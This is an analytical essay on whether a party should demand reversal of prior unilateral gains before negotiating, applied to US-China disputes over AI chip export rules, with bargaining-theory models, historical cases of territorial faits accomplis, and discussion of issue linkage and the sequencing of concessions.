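# Whether prior unilateral gains must be reversed before AI negotiations begin

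## The question, its terms and what can be reversed

In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule meant to keep Chinese companies from renting advanced American AI chips in data centres outside China. President Donald Trump was to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen days later, and the two governments were expected to hold a first dialogue on AI safety. The Straits Times reported in *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and asked for consultation. The ministry did not make withdrawing the rule a condition for talks.

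A party in China's position can go further and refuse to negotiate until the other side has undone what it did. Governments have made that demand over occupied land, missiles, enriched uranium and trade restrictions, and it can arise between a government and an AI company as easily as between two states. When is the demand justified, when does it work, and what can replace it? The answers depend partly on what can be reversed, because a party that has gained something in AI by acting alone cannot always give it back, even if it wants to.

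A unilateral gain is an advantage that one party obtains by its own act, without the consent of the party it affects. The term applies whether or not the act was justified, so it covers gains from a lawful export rule as well as from an invasion. Some gains are also faits accomplis, which one side takes quickly in the hope that the other will accept the result rather than fight to undo it. The status quo ante is the state of affairs before the disputed act, and reversal means restoring it by undoing the act.

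### Three demands that sound alike

Suppose China asks the United States to withdraw the November rule. Chinese officials may mean that they will not meet their US counterparts until the rule is withdrawn. Reversal is then a precondition, something a party demands before it will open or resume talks. China offers only its attendance in return, and the United States has to act without knowing what the talks will produce.

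Beijing might instead negotiate while the rule is in force and insist that the United States withdraw it as the first step after both sides sign. The Americans would then know what China had promised before they withdrew the rule, but they would still have to withdraw it before China delivered. Or Beijing might accept withdrawal as the last step, with the rule in force while China carries out its commitments.

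One can tell these apart by asking whether the party will attend talks while the measure still stands and, if so, who has to act first. Public statements often leave both points unclear. In June 2026, after an earlier American move on chips, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry urged the US to "correct its erroneous practices as soon as possible" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). The spokesperson was demanding reversal but did not tie the demand to any talks, so an American official who took it for a precondition would have thought the two sides further from a meeting than they were. A government that drops a precondition can still seek the reversal as a term of the final agreement, although its critics at home may well call the change surrender.

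Sequencing is the order in which the parties make their concessions. Linkage means making progress on one issue depend on another, as when a government will discuss AI safety only if chips are also on the agenda. Face-saving means arranging a concession so that the party making it does not appear to have given in. A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets if the two sides never agree. Gains made before talks matter largely because they change that payoff.

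### The range of responses

Between insisting on full reversal and simply turning up, the party that has lost out has several other things it can ask for.

| Response | What happens to the earlier gain | The same response applied to an export rule |
|---|---|---|
| Full reversal | The party gives it up and the status quo ante returns | The government repeals the rule |
| Partial reversal | The party gives up some of it and keeps the rest | The government frees some chips or countries from the rule |
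| Suspension | The party switches the measure off for a time and keeps the right to switch it on again | The government stops applying the rule until a set date |
| Standstill | The party keeps it and promises to take no further disputed steps while talks last | The rule stays, and no new one follows |
| Compensation | The party keeps it and hands over something else of value | The rule stays, and the government lowers a tariff |
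| Without-prejudice clause | It stays for now; both sides agree that nothing they do or tolerate during the talks strengthens or weakens anyone's legal claim | The rule stays, and the rival's attendance does not count as acceptance |
| Talks with no condition | It stays, and nobody promises anything about it | Officials meet with the rule in force |

Parties can combine these, and a standstill goes naturally with a without-prejudice clause. A single measure can also fit more than one row. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. It suspended the ban for a year in November 2025 and then, in November 2026, for two more months. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research organisation, told VOA that she read this as an extended suspension and "not an elimination of China's export-control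 regime" (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), published by Global Times, notes that a separate clause forbidding exports to American military users stayed in force throughout. The step was therefore a suspension, because it was temporary, and also a partial reversal, because it left the restriction on military users in place.

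Suspension and repeal differ in practice. Shortly before the extension, The Business Times pointed out in *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) that Beijing could bring back its restrictions just by letting the suspension lapse. After a repeal, it would have had to issue a new ban and answer for it.

### Which gains in AI can be undone

An AI model of the kind at issue here consists mostly of numbers called weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the model passes information through layers of connected nodes, and that each weight sets the strength of one connection. In a training run, the developer feeds the model vast amounts of text, images or other data while software adjusts the weights to improve the results. The first and largest stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds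 of thousands of specialised chips. "Compute" usually means these chips and the data centres that house them, whether the developer owns or rents them.

Running a finished model, known as inference, takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training and then run on a cluster of only a few. The developer can keep the weights on machines it controls and let customers send requests over the internet, which is called hosted access. Or it can publish the weights, so that anyone can download the model and "reuse, modify, or adapt" it (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026).

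An export rule is the easiest of these gains to undo on paper, because the government that made it can repeal it. The November rule itself repealed most of an older one, the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips that the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme. The scheme then stayed on the books for another year and a half, until BIS removed most of it in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

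But repeal does not by itself restore the trade. Late in 2025 Trump decided to let the American chip designer Nvidia sell its H200 chip, which is somewhat behind its best, to China, according to *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), in The Straits Times. In September 2026 Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported that the chips licensed for China were still not moving. The rival also adapts while a restriction lasts. On news of the November rule, shares in the Chinese chipmaker Semiconductor Manufacturing International rose by up to 9 per cent, which The Business Times attributed to investors betting on stronger demand for Chinese-made chips. If the company builds factories to meet that demand, a later repeal will not remove them, or give back the months in which a Chinese developer could not train a model for lack of chips.

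A developer can switch off a hosted model at any time, but it keeps the weights, so this is closer to a suspension than a reversal. Customers also keep the outputs they have already collected, and a competitor can use them for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Bengio and colleagues observe that distillation can spread advanced capabilities even when the original model's weights are private.

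Data centres are an intermediate case. Their owners can idle them but have little reason to demolish them, and most proposals for international control of AI do not ask them to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition of states locate existing chips, gather them in one place or a few, track new production and monitor use, starting with whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Under that plan, owners would keep the gain but lose some of its uses. Barnett treats powering off the chips as a last resort, because owners would then also lose the income from inference. These measures all depend on knowing where the chips are. Barnett thinks that once chips have spread widely without records, the spread may be effectively irreversible.

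Developers cannot recall model weights once they have published them. They can take down the download page, but copies that other people have made will still work, so Bengio and colleagues describe such releases as irreversible. By Barnett's figures, the weights of the biggest open models take up about a terabyte, the capacity of an ordinary portable drive.

Staff also remember which methods worked in a training run, even after the model is deleted. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. The range is too wide to rely on any single figure, but even at the low end, a developer with a year's worth of new methods needs only a third of the compute it needed before. If it then agrees to idle its data centre, it gives up less than an inspector would estimate by counting chips.

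Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rates a list of such developments by how hard they would be to reverse. He rates losing track of existing chips as "difficult" to reverse, and both continued progress in methods and the release of catastrophically dangerous models as "almost impossible". These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and he is concerned with models far more dangerous than most of those governments and companies now quarrel over. He doubts that anyone can take back a released model because software is easy to copy, and that reason applies to harmless models too.

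His paper also distinguishes undoing a gain from proving that it has been undone. A government repeals a rule in public, and inspectors from a rival state can see that a hall full of chips has no power. But a developer that deletes a model may be unable to show other states that no copy survives. If one side demands deletion before talks, the other could therefore comply fully and still get no credit. Limits on how chips are used are easier to check, which is a reason to ask for those instead.

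### Which state of affairs counts as the old one

Reversal requires a baseline date, from which the parties count gains as subject to reversal or limits. The parties usually dispute this date. Suppose A acts first, B responds, and they continue to alternate. If the baseline is set before A's opening act, A is the first mover and everything B did was a reply. If it is set a day later, so that A's opening act counts as part of the status quo, B becomes the first mover. Each side therefore benefits from a date just after one of its own acts and just before one of the other's. Both may be sincere in the date they propose, since people who respond to a provocation tend to remember it.

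American and Chinese trade measures show the pattern. BIS has widened its chip controls, though unevenly, since October 2022. China's minerals ban of December 2024 was retaliation for those controls, according to *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), in The Straits Times. If the baseline is September 2022, the first gain to be reversed is American, but if it falls between the American curbs that provoked the ban and the ban itself, the first is Chinese. American officials could also count distillation as a Chinese first move. In September 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies of using it to copy American models. It had made a similar charge in April, which the Chinese embassy called "baseless".

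Even if the baseline is the trade truce that Trump and Xi both accepted in October 2025, each government can say that the other departed from it first. The most relevant part of the truce was, according to The Business Times, only a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and Chinese minerals would keep flowing. Earlier in November 2026, before the chip rule came out, American officials were already complaining that rare-earth magnets were arriving more slowly and in smaller amounts than they had expected.

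Two parties can also accept the same date and disagree about what happened after it. BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to stop anyone from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. On that description, the ban was already part of the status quo and the rule took nothing new from China. The Chinese ministry described the rule as a departure from what the two leaders had agreed. According to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by WilmerHale, another law firm, BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the seller ships nothing to the customer. That makes it hard to maintain that such rentals were already forbidden. Still, the rules did forbid selling the same chips to the same companies, which helps explain why officials in Washington thought of renting as a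 gap.

The status quo was also moving, which is a more serious difficulty in AI than in a dispute over land. Forecasts made before the rule had nearly a third of China's advanced compute coming from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027. If the US government repealed the rule after a year, Chinese companies could rent again, but they would not recover the computing they would have done in the meantime. "Restoring the status quo ante" can thus mean returning to the conditions of a given day, or putting the injured party where it would by now have been. The second would require more, by an amount that grows with every month of delay, and it depends on a forecast that the other side is free to reject. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, expected another 7 per cent of China's compute to come from smuggled chips, and American negotiators would be unlikely to agree to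 count those in the baseline.

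## How a gain made before talks changes the bargain

Even if the two sides agree on a baseline date, a gain made after that date still changes what each would get if talks failed, and so changes the bargain. The mathematician John Nash formalized this idea in 1950. His bargaining solution uses each side's payoff if talks fail, called its disagreement payoff, to predict how the two will divide the value of an agreement.

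Powell (1996) notes that a bargainer who despairs of agreement can often use legal, military or political power to try to impose a settlement. Governments whose talks fail may therefore end up worse off than before, unlike a shopper who walks out over a price and keeps her money. Each government's disagreement payoff, which is what it gets if talks fail, has to include the effects of whatever the two sides would then do to each other.

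### Nash's solution, worked through

Write *a* and *b* for the disagreement payoffs of parties A and B, who are dividing a total of 100, and *x* for A's share. Nash's solution is the division that makes the product (*x* − *a*) × (100 − *x* − *b*) as large as possible. Each bracket is one side's gain from having a deal, and the product is largest when the two gains are equal. So each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus, which is whatever remains of the 100 after subtracting both disagreement payoffs:

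*x* = *a* + ½(100 − *a* − *b*) = 50 + ½(*a* − *b*)

Nash derived this from conditions he thought a reasonable settlement should meet, including that the parties waste nothing and that parties in identical positions get identical shares. A bargaining model by Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, suggests a more practical reason to expect a similar result: the side with the bigger share loses more from a breakdown, so it has less incentive to be tough. If that holds for gains above the disagreement payoff, the bargain should settle where both sides have the same amount to lose.

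Suppose an agreement between A and B is worth 100 in total, and each can count on 20 without one. They split the surplus of 60 equally, so each gets 50. Now suppose that before they meet, A acts on its own, perhaps by cutting B off from a supplier, which raises A's disagreement payoff to 40 and lowers B's to 10. The surplus is now 50, so each side adds 25 to its disagreement payoff, and A gets 65 to B's 35. The agreement is still worth 100, but 15 points have moved from B to A, 10 because A's disagreement payoff rose and 5 because B's fell.

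### What reversal and its substitutes do to the split

Now B refuses to talk until A undoes the act. If A ignores the demand, it keeps 40. If it complies, both disagreement payoffs return to 20, and A ends up with 50 if an agreement follows and 20 if none does. With *p* as the probability of agreement, A should reverse first only if

50*p* + 20(1 − *p*) ≥ 40

which works out at *p* ≥ 2/3. When agreement is less likely than that, A does better to sit on what it has, even though it would prefer an even split to a stalemate. B may fully intend to make a deal and still fail to convince A that the odds are that good.

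A may also suspect that B will give in. If A sees a 40 per cent chance that B will drop the demand and accept 35, then waiting is worth 0.4 × 65 + 0.6 × 40 = 50, the most A could get by reversing even if agreement were certain to follow. If A thinks the chance is higher than that, it will not reverse, whatever B promises.

A has grounds for the suspicion, because B ends up with 10 by staying away when it could have had 35. B can justify risking those 25 points if it thinks the chance that A will back down is at least 5/8. But once A has made it plain that it won't, B's refusal is credible only if it benefits B outside this dispute, most obviously by deterring later grabs. B would lose 15 points from each further grab of the same size, so the refusal has to prevent at least two of them to make up for the 25 points, and more if B cares less about the future than the present. A government that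 will face the same rival for decades might recover its loss this way, but a company in a one-off dispute probably can't.

The table shows how the split changes with what A does before the talks.

| What A does before talks | Payoffs without agreement (A, B) | Split with agreement (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the gain | 40, 10 | 65, 35 |
| Reverses it for good | 20, 20 | 50, 50 |
| Suspends it and can resume at no cost | 40, 10 | 65, 35 |
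| Suspends it, but resuming would cost A 10 | 30, 10 | 60, 40 |
| Keeps it and pays B 15 in advance | 25, 25 | 50, 50 |

A suspension that A can end at will does not by itself increase B's share. B gets some relief while it lasts, but both sides know that A will reinstate the measure if the talks fail, so they bargain as if it were still in force. B's share improves only if resuming the measure would hurt A, or if B uses the suspension to strengthen its own position. For example, a Chinese developer that buys chips during a six-month suspension still has them when it ends, which raises China's disagreement payoff.

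Where reversal is impossible, as with published model weights, a transfer of 15 from A to B restores the even split. If A makes the transfer in advance and the talks fail, it is left with only 25, so it needs a probability of agreement of at least 3/5. That is slightly lower than the probability reversal requires, because A keeps 5 more if the talks fail. If the parties instead write the transfer into the agreement, A risks nothing, but it could hold out for 65 and would need a reason outside this arithmetic to accept less.

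This analysis assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs. But gains in AI are often secret, and B may not believe that A's fallback is as good as A claims. Powell (2006) explains in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a party in B's position then faces a trade-off, because A is more likely to accept a larger offer but B keeps less. B's best offer usually carries some risk of refusal. A hidden gain may therefore prevent an agreement instead of only shifting its terms in A's favor, as a visible gain would.

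The example also assumes that the parties can divide the 100 at any point and pay for it in a common currency. If the dispute is over something that neither side will sell or share, there may be no payment equivalent to the 15. The example also ignores attitudes to risk, so a government that dreads ending up with 20 will want better odds than 2/3 before it reverses anything. Finally, it assumes that the parties bargain once, over an act that has already happened, and keep their promises.

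### Acting because talks are coming

A may have acted because it expected talks. Beccherle and Tirole (2010), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, model this for climate policy, where the 2009 Copenhagen conference had left binding emissions cuts to later negotiations. In their model, two regions first choose their own policies, such as how much to invest in clean equipment, and then bargain over emissions. A region that invests little at the start will find later cuts expensive, so it would pollute more if the talks failed. That lowers the other region's disagreement payoff, so the lax region gets a better deal. Beccherle and Tirole call this the brinkmanship effect.

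They find two more effects in the same direction. Each region would pollute more if talks failed, so it has less reason to invest in clean equipment now. And if each extra tonne of pollution does more damage than the last, a region that commits to polluting heavily pushes the others to cut back. Emissions after a delayed agreement are therefore always higher than if the regions had signed a binding one at the start. In some cases they are higher than if nobody had planned to negotiate.

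This can happen in the running example, where the disagreement payoffs are 20 each. Suppose A can take a step that costs it 8, adds 4 to its own disagreement payoff and cuts B's by 20. If no talks were expected, A would lose 4 by taking the step, so it wouldn't. If talks are expected, the new disagreement payoffs of 24 and 0 give A 62 of the 100. That leaves it with 54 after the cost, compared with 50 if it hadn't acted. If B has the same option, both will act. They then split the 100 evenly, but each ends up with only 42 after the cost. Neither would do better by holding back alone, since that would leave it with 38.

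The more bargaining power A has, the more reason it has to damage B's alternatives rather than build up its own. Beccherle and Tirole find that the brinkmanship effect is strongest for a region with a lot of bargaining power. If A could extract 80 per cent of the surplus instead of half, it would gain 8 points by taking 10 off B's disagreement payoff, and only 4 by adding 20 to its own. If it could extract just 20 per cent, those gains would be 2 and 16 points.

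This is the best case for making reversal a precondition. If A knew in advance that B would never negotiate over the proceeds of such a step, A would not give up 8 points to take it. But B has to convince A that it would refuse, which is hardest when the step badly weakens B's position. After the step that left B with a disagreement payoff of 0, B would lose 38 points by refusing to talk, compared with 25 in the original example. Beccherle and Tirole make a more modest proposal that if countries cannot yet agree on an ambitious treaty, they should at least limit the issue of permits that polluters can use in later years. This standstill would cover the future moves that would most distort the eventual bargain, but would not reverse past ones.

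### When one gain makes the next one easier

So far B has lost 15 points once. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, examines gains that also strengthen their owner for the next round. Two states share a territory. In every round, state 1 moves the border as a fait accompli, and state 2 either accepts this or goes to war, which one side wins outright. The odds depend on how much land each state held in the previous round, since state 1 has not had time to turn its latest gain into military strength. If state 2 accepts, it enters the next round with a worse disagreement payoff.

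Fearon shows that state 2 gives way instead of fighting immediately to prevent later losses, provided that small changes in territory make only small changes to the odds of winning. Each round, state 1 takes just enough land that state 2 finds fighting now no better than living with slightly less. In the simplest version, where a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, state 1 takes *c*(1 − *δ*)² of the territory per round. Here *c* is state 2's cost of war, and *δ* is the weight it puts on the next round relative to this one. If *δ* is 0.9 and the cost of war equals the value of holding all the territory for one round, state 1 takes 1 per cent of the territory each time. Starting from an even division, state 2 loses all its land after about fifty rounds.

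If land had no effect on military strength, state 1 could take 10 per cent in the first round and would then stop. When land does affect strength, state 2 resists more stubbornly because it knows that concessions will weaken it. State 1 therefore takes much thinner slices, but state 2 loses far more in the end. The model supports the fear that one tolerated grab invites another. It also counts against the hope of ending the process by standing firm, because no single slice is worth a war to state 2, and state 1 knows it.

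How far the process runs depends on how much extra territory improves a state's chances. If a small advantage improves them greatly when territory is almost evenly split, the larger state gradually absorbs the smaller one. If it makes little difference, the two converge on a rough balance and the concessions stop. For AI, the equivalent question is whether a lead in chips or models makes it easier to get further ahead. If it does, B has more to fear from future grabs than from the 15 points it has already lost.

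War does break out in Fearon's model if gaining one piece of land, such as the far bank of a river, sharply raises state 1's chance of winning a war. State 1 would like to promise not to exploit this advantage but cannot bind itself, so state 2 fights rather than give up the land. Powell thinks the jump has to be fairly large. In his version, if war destroys a fixed fraction of what is at stake, say 20 per cent, the chance of winning must jump by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

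Powell calls this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer some deal to conflict, but one of them will later have reason to break it. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. B is stronger now, and by using its strength at once it could secure 130 of the total, leaving A with 30 and destroying the other 40. By next year, though, A will be strong enough to guarantee itself 80. Both would do better with a peaceful deal that gave B 145 and A 55. But even if A gives B all 100 this year, the deal requires it to give B another 45 next year, which would leave A with 55 when it could take 80. A can therefore credibly promise B no more than 120, so B uses its strength now. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power (here 50, because A's guaranteed payoff rises from 30 to 80) is larger than the surplus from agreeing (here 40).

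A party in B's position may therefore demand reversal because of what the gain will let A do later, regardless of the harm it has done so far. B can put little trust in A's promise to use its new strength gently, and would benefit much more from removing the source of that strength. The parties can sometimes bargain over that source directly, for instance by capping the number of chips A may run, as long as B can check. Fearon and Powell are writing about war, however. A party that refuses to meet gives up a deal, but it doesn't defeat its rival or get anything back, so refusal involves smaller losses and achieves less than the fighting in their models.

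### How states have taken territory

Fearon's state 1 grabs first and leaves the other side to react, and most governments that have taken land from a rival seem to have done the same. In *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017), Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, counts 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli from 1918 to 2016, and only thirteen cases in which a publicly declared threat led another state to cede land. Altman says scholars have paid the fait accompli little attention, though Ahmer Tarar published an article on its strategic logic a year earlier.

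The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) points out that there were only 84 distinct episodes of land seizure. In 28 of them the target immediately tried to retake the land, and Altman counts each attempt as a further seizure. Even on the lower figure, seizures outnumber cessions under threat by more than six to one, and since 1945 the count is 82 to two. Altman leaves out conquests by brute force, such as Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, in which the attacker overwhelms the defender rather than gambling on its restraint. He also counts only public threats, so cessions after a private warning would be missing. The comparison can't show whether seizing land works better than threatening, because it includes the thirteen threats that succeeded but not those that failed.

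A seizure also does not always become a lasting gain. The target fought back at once in a third of the 84 episodes. It did not in the other 56, which suggests that many of those seizures held, though a government can also recover land years later. Those who seize land consider the risk of retaliation when choosing it. Altman reports in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) that they have increasingly seized small areas with few inhabitants and no garrison, where the other side is less likely to go to war.

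His book *Taking Territory* (2026) extends the data to 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice from Dartmouth College's Dickey Center, where he was once a fellow, the book argues that miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945. It also finds that the motives often involved image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers.

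Those motives are one reason to be careful about applying the record to technology. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the material or ethnic value of the land largely fails to explain why disputes have escalated since 1945. More often, they think, people seize territory to be seen seizing it. But a government that restricts chip exports usually wants its rival to have fewer chips, and a company that trains a stronger model wants the model. Such gains change what each side would get if talks failed much more than seizing land of little value does.

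A state can also hand land back years later, in full view, which no developer can do with a training method or a set of copied weights. A state that seizes land takes it from another state, but a developer that trains a model takes no model from anyone, so its rivals may be worse off only by comparison. Altman's counts are good evidence that governments often prefer to act without asking first. They are much weaker evidence of how often a rival would tolerate an AI gain, or of what would persuade the side that made the gain to give it up.

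### When a precondition is worth setting

Deepak Malhotra, who teaches negotiation at Harvard Business School, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2009 that governments set preconditions far too readily. He thinks a precondition is worth setting only if the other side is able to meet it and can do so without significantly weakening its bargaining power. Otherwise the other side will refuse and be blamed for the failure, which suits politicians who never wanted talks.

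The Tamil Tigers could meet Sri Lanka's demand that they stop fighting before talks because they controlled all the anti-government violence, and they could resume fighting if the talks failed. Israel made a similar demand of the Palestinian Authority, which could not comply because it did not control Hamas. A government that insisted another state recall published model weights before talks would make the same mistake of demanding something the other side could not do.

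Malhotra's second question matters more in the running example. Reversal would reduce A's disagreement payoff from 40 to 20, so by his reasoning B should expect A to refuse and should not make it a precondition. He would accept a suspension that A can end at will, because A keeps its leverage, but for the same reason the split stays at 65 to 35. A ceasefire on those terms is still worth having, since people stop dying during the talks. But the preconditions Malhotra recommends will not help B if its complaint is about the split itself.

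His critics can say that he protects A's leverage without asking how A got it. If B follows his advice, it joins the talks and accepts 35, and observers learn that seizing an advantage before talks is worth 15 points. This matters because, in Beccherle and Tirole's model, steps that would otherwise leave a party worse off become worthwhile once it expects to bargain afterwards. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, took a firmer line on North Korea and called adherence to its earlier agreements "the minimum precondition" for more talks. A government that can break one agreement and still negotiate the next has little reason to keep either.

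Malhotra would rather raise such breaches during negotiations. He argued that North Korea's leaders might be unable to concede anything beforehand without looking weak at home, and that the country's nuclear programme kept growing while the others waited. That last point applies with some force to AI. Suppose A's disagreement payoff rises by 2 points for every month that B refuses to negotiate. After ten months the payoff is 60, and the split has moved from 65–35 to 75–25. B's refusal has left it without a deal for ten months and with a worse deal at the end.

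The critics are right about the incentive, but a refusal removes it only if future rivals believe that B will hold out, and B's payoffs give them reason to doubt it. When a gain grows with time and A can wait, B will usually do better to attend and argue for reversal or compensation as a term of the agreement. B can still insist on a standstill first. A can comply and keep the 40 it already has, so the demand passes both of Malhotra's tests. A standstill also stops A's position from improving while they talk. It does not deter rivals from seizing a gain before talks, however, and if B expects to face many more such gains, refusing may be worth the loss of 25 points.

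## Linking issues, ordering concessions and saving face

A party that attends the talks and asks for reversal as a term of the agreement has to offer something in return. It may have nothing the other side wants on the disputed issue, so negotiators often look for a second issue on which it does.

### Joining two issues

Suppose the United States could withdraw a rule on chip exports, and China could let American inspectors into its largest data centres. If the rule were withdrawn, China would gain 30 and the United States would lose 10. If the inspections went ahead, the United States would gain 25 and China would lose 10. If officials negotiate each issue separately and no money changes hands, both negotiations will fail, because each would require one government to give up 10 for nothing. If they put both issues into one agreement, the United States comes out 15 ahead and China 20.

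Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, explain linkage as this kind of exchange. They offered this as a second rationale because most linkages in the news at the time looked more like attempts by governments to use an advantage in one area to gain in another. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, covers both possibilities and adds a worse one. Adding an issue can create a deal or let one side take more for itself, but it can also wreck a deal the parties would otherwise have made. The table gives an invented example of each.

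| Effect of joining the issues | Withdrawing the chip rule (US, China) | Safety agreement (US, China) | Both together (US, China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates a deal | −10, +30 | +25, −10 | +15, +20 |
| Moves gains to China | −5, +15 | +10, +10 | +5, +25 |
| Destroys a deal | −40, +15 | +10, +10 | −30, +25 |

In the lower two rows, the safety agreement might be a hotline for AI accidents, which both governments would sign on its own merits. China says it will sign only if Washington also withdraws the chip rule. If withdrawal lowers Washington's payoff by 5, the demand works, provided Washington believes it. Washington then gets 5 instead of the 10 it would have got from the hotline alone, which is still better than the zero it would get by refusing. If withdrawal lowers its payoff by 40, Washington refuses, and both sides lose a hotline they would have agreed to without China's demand.

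China makes the same demand in both cases. Its officials have to guess how much withdrawal would hurt the Americans, who have a strong incentive to exaggerate, so they may disbelieve a true answer and lose the hotline by mistake. Linking issues also makes talks more cumbersome, as Sebenius warns. In Washington, the Commerce Department runs the chip controls, while diplomats would presumably negotiate the hotline, and a package deal would need both.

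A precondition makes even the trade in the top row risky for the United States. If China won't discuss inspections until the United States drops the rule, the United States should agree only if it sees at least a 40 per cent chance that the talks will deliver them (0.4 × 25 = 10). It could accept a lower chance if the rule were easy to bring back.

### Nuclear talks and arms for Taiwan

American and Chinese officials met in November 2023 to discuss nuclear arms control. In July 2024 China's Foreign Ministry announced that it would hold off on another round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. The ministry said the sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the talks (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024). *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists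 just over $1 billion in packages that Washington had approved since the November meeting, for military electronics, spare parts for fighter jets, drones and loitering munitions. A State Department spokesperson replied that linking the two issues "undermines strategic stability".

Nuclear risk was the easier issue, since talking about it committed nobody to anything. For Washington, ending the arms sales would have meant changing its policy on Taiwan, so the case looks like the bottom row of the table. The ministry also left its demand vague. It asked the United States to respect China's "core interests" and "create necessary conditions", without naming a contract to cancel or a level of sales it would accept. American officials who wanted to comply would not have known when they had done enough. But the vagueness also meant that China could decide at any time that conditions had improved,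 and nobody could prove that it had backed down.

The sales continued, and in December 2025 President Trump approved a record $11 billion in arms for Taiwan, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s envoy prods Trump administration on stalled arms sale*. He then held up a further $14 billion package and called such sales a "very good negotiating chip" with Beijing. NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump* reported that Taiwan was still waiting for the package in mid-November 2026. China wanted that delay, but it began nearly two years after the suspension of nuclear talks, while the two leaders were trying to calm a trade dispute. There is little reason to think the suspension caused it.

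The two governments had begun talking about nuclear weapons anyway. In September 2026 American officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had been holding quiet talks with China about its growing arsenal and an alleged nuclear test. Officials from both countries also attended an unpublicised meeting of five nuclear-armed states in New York in early October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). A week later the Chinese embassy in Washington publicly repeated that consultations were possible only if the United States created the conditions for them, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *中國駐美使館* (2026).

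On 19 November Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Trump had neither approved nor cancelled the $14 billion package. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi also left out an older Chinese precondition, that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts in their arsenals before China will discuss its own. Trump said the Chinese had asked him whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they stopped building. If so, they had begun to treat the cuts as something to negotiate rather than a precondition for talks.

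China's refusal therefore lasted more than two years and did not stop the sales. China may have lost little by refusing, though. Its arsenal was expanding quickly, and a government in that position might prefer to delay arms control whatever happened in Taiwan. Its public statements would look the same whether it wanted to stop the sales or delay the talks. Similarly, if a country that was catching up in AI refused safety talks because of a dispute over chips, its rival could not tell whether it wanted the chips or the delay.

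### Who moves first

Even a package that benefits both sides can fail over the order of the steps. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations*, a 1998 article by the political scientist Deborah Welch Larson, explains that in a sequential exchange the party that moves first risks exploitation and has to trust the other. In the top row of the table, if the United States withdraws its rule first, China gains 30 and can avoid losing 10 by keeping the inspectors out. If the inspectors go in first, the United States has what it wanted and can avoid losing 10 by keeping the rule. Whoever goes first may lose 10 and get nothing in return.

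The parties can try to act at the same time, as governments do when they swap prisoners. This suits concessions that take the same amount of time. A government can repeal an export rule in a day, but inspectors may need months to establish what a data centre is doing, so one side would finish long before the other.

They can also break the exchange into pieces. If Washington frees a tenth of the chips and Beijing then opens a tenth of the sites, neither has more than 1 at risk at any time. But whoever is due to move last can withhold its final piece without risk, and if the other side foresees that, it has less reason to make its own final move, or the one before. Small steps work better when neither side knows which will be the last, or when both expect to need each other afterwards. Some concessions, such as publishing a model's weights, can't be divided into steps.

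Both methods assume that one side is willing to start. In 1962 Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, proposed a way to start that he called GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side announces that it wants to reduce tension, says what it will do and by when, and does it on schedule whether or not the other has promised anything. It invites the other side to respond in whatever way it chooses. The steps are easy to verify, and small enough that the side taking them could still defend itself if the other took advantage. If the rival responds well, the next step can be larger. If the rival exploits the gesture, the initiator retaliates only to the same extent, then tries again.

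President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would hold no more nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as other states held none. The Soviet government let its newspapers print the speech and stopped jamming American broadcasts, and by August the two countries had signed a partial test ban. But Kennedy also announced in that speech that test-ban talks would soon open in Moscow, so it is hard to say how much the gesture helped.

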